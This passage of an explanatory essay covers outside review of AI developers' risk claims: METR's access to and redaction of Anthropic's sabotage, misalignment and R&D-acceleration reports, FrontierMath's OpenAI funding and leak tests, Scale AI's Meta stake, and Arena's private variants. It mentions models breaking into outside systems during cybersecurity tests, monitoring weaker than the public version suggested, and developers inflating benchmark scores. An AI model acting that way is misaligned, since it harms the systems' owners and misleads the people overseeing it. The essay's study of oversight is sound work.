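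This is a compromise, because a developer can't explain exactly how it trains its models without helping competitors, but readers can't properly judge an argument with parts missing. How well METR can stand in for other readers depends on what Anthropic shows it and what Anthropic lets it repeat, and both have changed from review to review.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried this with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. The report covered models already in public use, so METR had early access only to the evidence about them.

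According to the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report on August 20, including the passages it planned to redact and the replacement text. The team also received a draft review by Anthropic's staff and permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. The silo widened before publication, when the team was allowed to share the report and its own review with the rest of METR's core staff.

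Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions under four headings:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its stated reasons were good ones
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were small and mostly concerned technical details of training and differences between models. It agreed that they protected against misuse or kept commercial secrets. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction, which readers of the public version could not check themselves.

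The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended a public summary. Anthropic added one, so readers knew where they were relying on METR. But METR could not directly verify one important input, Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model.

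METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. It published the questions but could not publish the answers. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. This was a good check in principle, because employees who haven't read the official answers can't easily match their accounts to them, but METR had managed only one interview by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

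METR achieved more by asking follow-up questions. As with GPT-5, one question was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but if METR had accepted it, the public would have read the same mistake in an outside review.

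METR's criticisms also changed. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is partly the purpose of a review. But readers of the final documents learn little about how weak Anthropic's first draft was, and so about how reliable its reports would be without a reviewer.

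In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the report as first received and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first review. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees

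METR's next review came out on May 8, 2026. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could greatly speed up progress on dangerous technology, including AI itself. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

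According to the appendix to METR's updated review, a small METR team received a non-public supplement to the report on March 6 and could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two final versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one on the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

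Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. It could also have vetoed publication altogether, but METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have left people asking what had happened to the review. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, not a general veto.

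The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% therefore had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, though only the second estimate would support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

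Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic messaged these employees directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It was reasonable to ask, since people misread survey questions, but asking only the employees whose answers implied more risk was a problem.

Suppose that four of the 16 think the model could replace a researcher, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box. One of the four then answers no and three of the 12 answer yes, so the survey shows six yeses. If Anthropic questions only those six, it corrects the three mistaken yeses but misses the mistaken no, and its final count is three when the true number is four.

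METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. The survey's wording could encourage reassuring answers too. Staff could read in its title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR knew the wording only because Anthropic had shared the questions privately.

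METR treated the small sample as a minor weakness. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them with probability

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%

METR had a further reason for caution. In its own trial with experienced programmers in 2025, people had misjudged how much AI helped them.

### What private access corrected

Anthropic had summarized the survey by writing, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It told METR privately that it had followed up with five employees and that one never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the summary was inaccurate, and that an accurate version would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

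The numerical difference is small, but no outsider could have discovered it, because the summary counted a missing answer as a no. METR also noticed that the survey question was about "modest" improvements to the tools, but the report left out that word, which made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and dropped them from its updated review, apart from an explanation in the appendix. As in March, METR advised readers to use the original.

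METR saw only summaries of the five follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but the summaries are weaker evidence than the messages would have been. If an employee had replied that they didn't want to argue, for example, a summary might have left that out.

The phrase "no redactions" can also mislead readers. It means that Anthropic did not redact METR's review. Anthropic's own report also had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but only because much of the evidence behind it was never in the text. A redaction would at least have shown readers that something was missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

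METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any key field. Outsiders could see some of this evidence, but they can't see such evidence for an unreleased model.

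### New terms in the autumn

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it for ten business days under an unpaid agreement to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. With OpenAI, by contrast, the company's communications and legal team had to approve METR's own post. METR could refuse to sign something it thought was wrong, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

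Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external test findings were consistent with this. However, METR had noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Consistency is also weak evidence, because a test that can't distinguish a 50% speed-up from a doubling is consistent with both.

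Anthropic had published another risk report in August, covering the period up to July 15. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have asked for an external review but had not, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two parts of the report anyway.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

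After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the pilot, METR could tell readers that the redactions left them with a fair picture, but this time the public version alone would have left them too reassured. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, and it allowed METR to publish the criticism. But the public learned only that the withheld evidence made the monitoring look weaker, and couldn't judge how much weaker.

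Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

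### The November assessment

Meanwhile, METR was working on a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, staff numbers and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

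Even this access had limits. METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that the interviews excluded certain sensitive topics and that Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a few cases. The unreleased models appeared under names such as "Model 3" rather than Anthropic's own codenames, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

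METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but gave METR the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In the redaction summary that opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

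The terms had changed a good deal in a year, as had Anthropic's use of them:

| METR's work | Main non-public access | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic redacted from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | full report, written answers, one staff interview | publication review under an NDA | nothing |
| Survey review, May 2026 | supplement, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | redaction and general veto | nothing |
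| Opus 5.5 summary, September 2026 | the unreleased model | review and editing, with METR's sign-off | not stated |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | full report | redaction and general veto | nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | redaction of non-public information | most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed the least material when its powers to remove it were broadest, so a reader can't judge openness from the contract alone. Anthropic had more to remove in the autumn because METR learned far more then than in its earlier reviews.

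### Anthropic's reason and METR's response

According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave a longer defence, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for others, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

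Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because if faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods for achieving it is dangerous too. But those methods become more valuable as AI speeds up research, so the case for secrecy is strongest when the public most needs to know what is happening. The same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider can't tell how much safety and commercial interest each contributed to a particular redaction.

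Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged its report did not give the public transparent evidence, and that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. This goes further than METR's statement, which suggests that readers who saw the evidence might disagree about it.

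On the same day, METR published its other review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

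*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

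Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was also the kind of sentence that only someone with the private version could recognise as misleading. METR's later figures leave room for a similar argument. If Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

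times the old rate. The company could still truthfully deny that AI had doubled the pace by itself. A reader interested in the danger would care more that progress had doubled.

### Trusting a reviewer about unseen evidence

A reviewer's criticism usually tells a reader more than its agreement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's public report understates a problem. A reviewer who depends on the developer for access might publicly complain 60% of the time if the report does understate it, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the reviewer complains, the probability that the report understates the problem rises to

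0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

If the reviewer doesn't complain, the probability falls only to about 30%. These numbers are hypothetical, but a complaint is stronger evidence than silence whenever a reviewer is more likely to stay quiet about a real problem than to invent one. METR's statement that Anthropic had understated its acceleration therefore deserves considerable weight. Its finding that the pilot's redactions were harmless deserves less weight, but still some, particularly because METR explained which redactions had mattered.

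Readers also have to trust METR more for some conclusions than for others. METR published an estimate, based on Anthropic's combined index of test scores, that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers can dispute these choices without seeing the redacted evidence. If Anthropic later releases the models concerned, outsiders can test them to check whether the scores look right.

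The forecast is much harder to assess. METR saw no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR's own understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail, and METR was not confident in its conclusion, so readers have little basis for being more confident.

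It also matters who supplied the evidence. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR probably could not have understood the data without such people, but they could have influenced how METR interpreted it even if everything they said was true. METR also disclosed that one of its evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic.

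A second reviewer with the same access would help. METR's team had some internal disagreements about the November findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so another competent team might have reached a different estimate from the same documents. Formal audits also define levels of assurance, which indicate how thorough the checking was. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. Legislators could then read the evidence without making it public, though they would probably need people like METR's staff to explain it.

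## FrontierMath and Scale AI: tests that a developer paid for or part-owned

OpenAI and Anthropic could limit METR's access or edit its text, but they did not own its test questions, because METR controls the tasks it uses. OpenAI did own the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. The problems are original and nearly all unpublished, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, so nobody has to judge a proof.

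### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. A team of more than 60 mathematicians had created the problems under strict secrecy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and that Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in common online tools. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the questions and answers.

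On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The best earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch released a new version of its paper the same day and thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from this acknowledgment that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

Those facts came out in January 2025, after the LessWrong post drew attention to the funding. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI could see the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any model on FrontierMath and publish the score, which gave it more freedom than METR has with unreleased models,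 but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied under the LessWrong post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data until around o3's launch. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and it had not named the lab.

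The contract only partly explains this. It barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI to the mathematicians, but Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Some might have declined to take part if they had known.

### A promise not to train

Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems to train its models. Several people urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that it would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. Another commenter thought a written promise would still be worth having, since breaking it would expose OpenAI to greater legal risk.

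A promise not to train on FrontierMath also doesn't stop a developer from running it on many trial versions of a model and keeping the best scorer. This inflates the score even if no problem enters the training data, as the earlier example of 20 model versions showed. A developer that had to send each model to Epoch for marking could do this far less often. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, which would rule out this use as well as training.

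Some readers wondered why this mattered, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard mathematics to train on. Others answered that good tests at this level are much scarcer than training problems. They also thought that some contributors had meant to help the world notice dangerous abilities, and would not have wanted to give a developer a target. That complaint about consent would stand even if OpenAI had reported its score honestly.

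### Two scores for o3

Epoch's own test of the released o3 made people more suspicious. In results published on April 18, 2025, the model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The economist Paul Romer had already written in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that many people found the earlier claim literally unbelievable. He said OpenAI had secretly paid for the test, received privileged access to the answers, and then graded its own results. The score fell by more than half under outside testing, which, on this view, is what one would expect if OpenAI had trained or tuned o3 on the problems.

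There are also several innocent explanations, most of which appear in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing power for each problem, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems cannot explain the whole difference. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 solutions. If the larger set contained the original 180, o3 would have solved only 16% of those even if all 29 solutions were among them.

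The model itself had changed too. ARC Prize, a different non-profit, described a similar fall on its own visual puzzles in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The December preview of o3 had scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models and that the released one could not use as much computing power when answering.

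This makes the FrontierMath gap look less suspicious, but the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had included 75% of the puzzle dataset in the preview's training and had not directly trained the released model on it. Some of the drop in puzzle scores may therefore be due to the preview's training on the test's own material, which is what critics suspected had happened with FrontierMath.

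Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and that Epoch's result was close to the lower one. The same was true of o3-mini, a smaller model, which scored 11% in Epoch's test. Glazer did not know what explained the higher scores. He suggested extreme computing power, extra tools, or a majority vote among many attempts, and was fairly sure that no member of the public could get such results from the model.

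So the 25% may well have been a real score for a system that customers could not use. The released model's weak result is some evidence against memorisation. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have scored much higher than 10%, even with little reasoning time. But this evidence does not cover the December version, which OpenAI tested itself.

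In January 2025 Glazer said that he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before completing its own evaluation. He said Epoch was "currently developing" a holdout set for that evaluation, though Besiroglu wrote about the set as if it already existed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, noted in March that no results from the holdout set seemed to be public.

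### What a holdout set can detect

A gap between a model's scores on shared and held-out problems suggests a leak, but chance can also produce one. Imagine that a model solves 40% of 250 shared problems and 30% of 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 250 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

The 10-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six, so the gap is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

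Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out problems. With the same two scores, Epoch would need to hold out nearly 140 problems for a 10-point gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The sponsor would also have paid for each of those problems without being able to use it fully.

A small holdout set can miss a fairly large leak. If a model would score 30% without leaked answers, memorising the answers to only about 36 of the 250 shared problems would raise its score on that set to 40%. The test is better at detecting large-scale cheating, as in the earlier example, where half the questions had leaked and the 30-point gap was too large to attribute to luck.

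Epoch has since published a real comparison that closely resembles the invented one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for problems whose solutions OpenAI has and problems whose solutions Epoch holds out. Tiers 1–3 are the original collection, and Tier 4 is a later set of harder problems. The model was GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
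|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | solved 52% of 237 | solved 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | solved 25% of 28 | solved 55% of 20 |

The first gap is in the direction a leak would produce, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors. The second is three times as large and in the opposite direction, which a leak can't explain, because memorised answers can't make a model better at problems whose answers it has never seen. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. If the Tier 4 sets were equally hard, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time.

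An earlier result also shows no sign that OpenAI's access raised its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out. If access had made no difference, one would expect three or four of the eight to come from the held-out set. With only 20 held-out problems, however, a modest effect would be very hard to detect.

The Tier 4 holdout set is better protected than the one for Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has the statements of all the Tiers 1–3 problems, including those whose solutions Epoch keeps, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them, or run a model a thousand times on each and take the most common answer. For Tier 4, Epoch also keeps the statements of the holdout problems. As with SecureBio's questions, this protects them only until the first test sends them to the developer's computers.

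Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 without sending the questions to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so anyone can run it, and Epoch used another company's servers "for data security". With a closed model, Epoch can't keep the questions from the developer unless the developer agrees to something like the secure enclaves described earlier.

Faults in the test make all these comparisons less certain. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The GPT-5.4 Pro figures come from the older version, so faulty problems may account for an unknown part of the gaps.

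Errors in an answer key can help reveal a leak, however. If the key gives 12 where the correct answer is 14, a model trained on the key may answer 12, while a model that solves the problem will answer 14 and be marked wrong. If a model repeated several such errors, the tester would have much stronger evidence than a 10-point gap and would not need a holdout set. This works only if the errors were already in the key when the developer received it and no common mistake in solving the problem leads to the same wrong answer.

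OpenAI's special access has not kept it ahead of its competitors on the hardest problems. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This shows that a developer can do very well without seeing the solutions, but not how GPT-5.5 would have done if OpenAI had never seen them. Since GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, memorised answers could not have added many points to what it could do anyway, so any such effect is harder to detect than when models solved a tenth of the problems.

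### Epoch's rules since 2025

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future tests and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the test or by selling access to any company that wanted it. Epoch would also tell every contributor who the funders were, and it would not release a test without disclosing them.

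These commitments did not change the original contract. After the 2026 revision, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. So when readers compare OpenAI's score on the test with Google's, OpenAI still has most of the answers and Google has none.

Epoch's next mathematics test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, follows the new rules and also reduces the need for secrecy. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot. The test uses problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. One asks for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians believe one exists, but nobody had found it when the pilot was released. A program that Epoch calls a verifier can quickly check any candidate.

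The problems in this test are unsolved, so there are no solutions to leak. If a model solves one, Epoch removes the problem from the test because later models could look up the answer. Epoch doesn't publish percentage scores for this test, so companies have no ranking to manipulate.

Epoch sells access to the verifiers on uniform terms and never exclusively, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of the pilot. A buyer must tell both Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem if the verifier accepts a solution. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, so one developer again had access that its competitors did not.

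The advantage matters less this time. With a verifier, OpenAI could generate a million candidate solutions, check them automatically and train a model on those that passed. But if this produced the missing polynomial, it would be a real discovery, however many attempts it took. The greater risk is that a faulty verifier might approve an answer that misses the point of the problem, as Epoch acknowledges. A company that can run the verifier as often as it likes is more likely to come across such an answer. Epoch requires a mathematician to confirm a solution before counting it in its headline results, which is a reasonable safeguard.

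Epoch still takes money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two projects for OpenAI in 2026, one for the verifiers and one called a "FrontierMath Data Audit". It also lists work for Google DeepMind and xAI, among others. Epoch publishes the size of most large donations but not what its clients pay, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000.

Donations seem to matter much more to Epoch's survival. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. If that is roughly right, Epoch could survive losing OpenAI as a client, which would be hard for a testing firm with five clients and no donors. Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.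 These give it some interest in the success of the industry as a whole, though not obviously in one company's test score.

Epoch AI's paid evaluations of finished models are some evidence that clients don't control the results. xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits to test Grok 4, but Epoch signed no NDA and committed to publishing whatever it found. It published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Technical errors had interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch scored these as they stood, which generally meant marking them wrong. A tester trying to please its client could have excluded them. Google commissioned a test of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on similar terms, with Epoch keeping editorial control, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

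Pre-release testing was harder to fit into these rules. In 2025 Sevilla liked the idea but worried that NDAs would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned. Epoch later accepted pre-release access to GPT-5.4 and published the model's scores, including the held-out results, which a sponsor would have the most reason to suppress if they were bad.

### Scale AI and Meta

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath but owned no part of Epoch. Scale AI has a closer tie to a developer, Meta. Scale mainly supplies AI companies with training data, hiring large numbers of people to write and grade examples. It also ranks models on public leaderboards using private test questions. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, named Scale as an outside evaluator. In June, Meta bought about 49% of the company for roughly $14 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its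 AI work and stayed on Scale's board.

Scale said that it remained independent and would not give Meta its customers' data. The promise did not satisfy the customers that competed directly with Meta. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere, and OpenAI said it had already begun to wind down its work with Scale.

Developers had good reason to be cautious even if they trusted Scale's staff. A developer that orders 50,000 examples of a model filling in tax forms reveals what its next product may do, and an executive could pass that on without copying a file. Developers could also easily protect themselves by switching to another firm that sells the same service.

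People who read Scale's leaderboards have no comparable remedy. Scale kept publishing them after the sale, and in September 2025 it added SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with a held-out portion. Holding out that portion keeps the answers from developers with no connection to Scale. Whether it also keeps them from Meta, Scale's largest outside shareholder, depends on the firewall between the two companies, which readers can't inspect.

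A holdout set would also not reveal a bias in the choice of questions. If Scale knew that Meta's models were good at short programming tasks and poor at long ones, it could write a test made up mostly of short tasks. Meta's models would do equally well on the shared and the held-out questions, so comparing the scores would not reveal the bias. Epoch could in theory have favoured OpenAI in the same way, but Epoch is a non-profit and has no shareholder whose value would fall after a bad result for OpenAI.

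It is unclear whether Scale could test a Meta model without breaking AEF-1's rule against control by the developer. Meta's shares reportedly carry no votes, so Scale could argue that Meta has no control. A sceptic could reply that a senior Meta executive sits on Scale's board, and that Scale would find it hard to ignore a shareholder that owns nearly half the company. Full ownership would be clearer, because readers would know to treat Scale's tests as Meta's own.

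Outsiders can look for favouritism by comparing Scale's rankings with those of testers that have no tie to Meta. Suppose Meta's models ranked sixth on average both at Scale and elsewhere before June 2025, then rose to third at Scale but stayed sixth elsewhere. Someone should investigate that gap, though it might have an innocent cause, since a new test can happen to suit one company's models. Meta also releases too few models a year for the comparison to provide strong evidence quickly.

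## Chatbot Arena: private testing before a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where the public compares AI models and votes on their answers. Users make up the questions as they go, so nobody can own them in advance the way OpenAI owned FrontierMath's. But a developer can enter an unreleased model under a codename, learn its score privately and then decide whether to release the model. Two disputes in April 2025 were about what developers could gain from this.

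### From votes to a rating

A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and later votes in the same conversation do not count if the user knows which models are answering.

Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model *i* a strength πᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

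πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes together. It can therefore rank two models that have never met, as long as other comparisons connect them. It reports the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model that leads another by *d* points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points only about 51%.

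Unreleased models take part under codenames, such as "nano-banana" for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. According to Arena, by late April 2025 users had tried more than 400 public models and taken part in more than 300 pre-release tests. Any visitor to Arena might get an answer from a secret model, whereas at METR only a few vetted people can use one. Only Arena and the developer learn how a secret model scored on Arena.

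### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second. This confused users, who did not find it better than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article from later that month, gives a likely reason. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one available to users.

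In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. They released more than 2,000 battle results so that people could see what voters had preferred, and added the publicly available version to the site. They also promised to update their rules.

A reader who chose Maverick because of its rank would have got a different model from the one voters had rated, even if the votes were sincere. Similarly, OpenAI's customers could not use the version of o3 that had scored 25% on FrontierMath.

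### Twenty-seven private variants

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of these records were public. To find private tests, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' responses about their identity.

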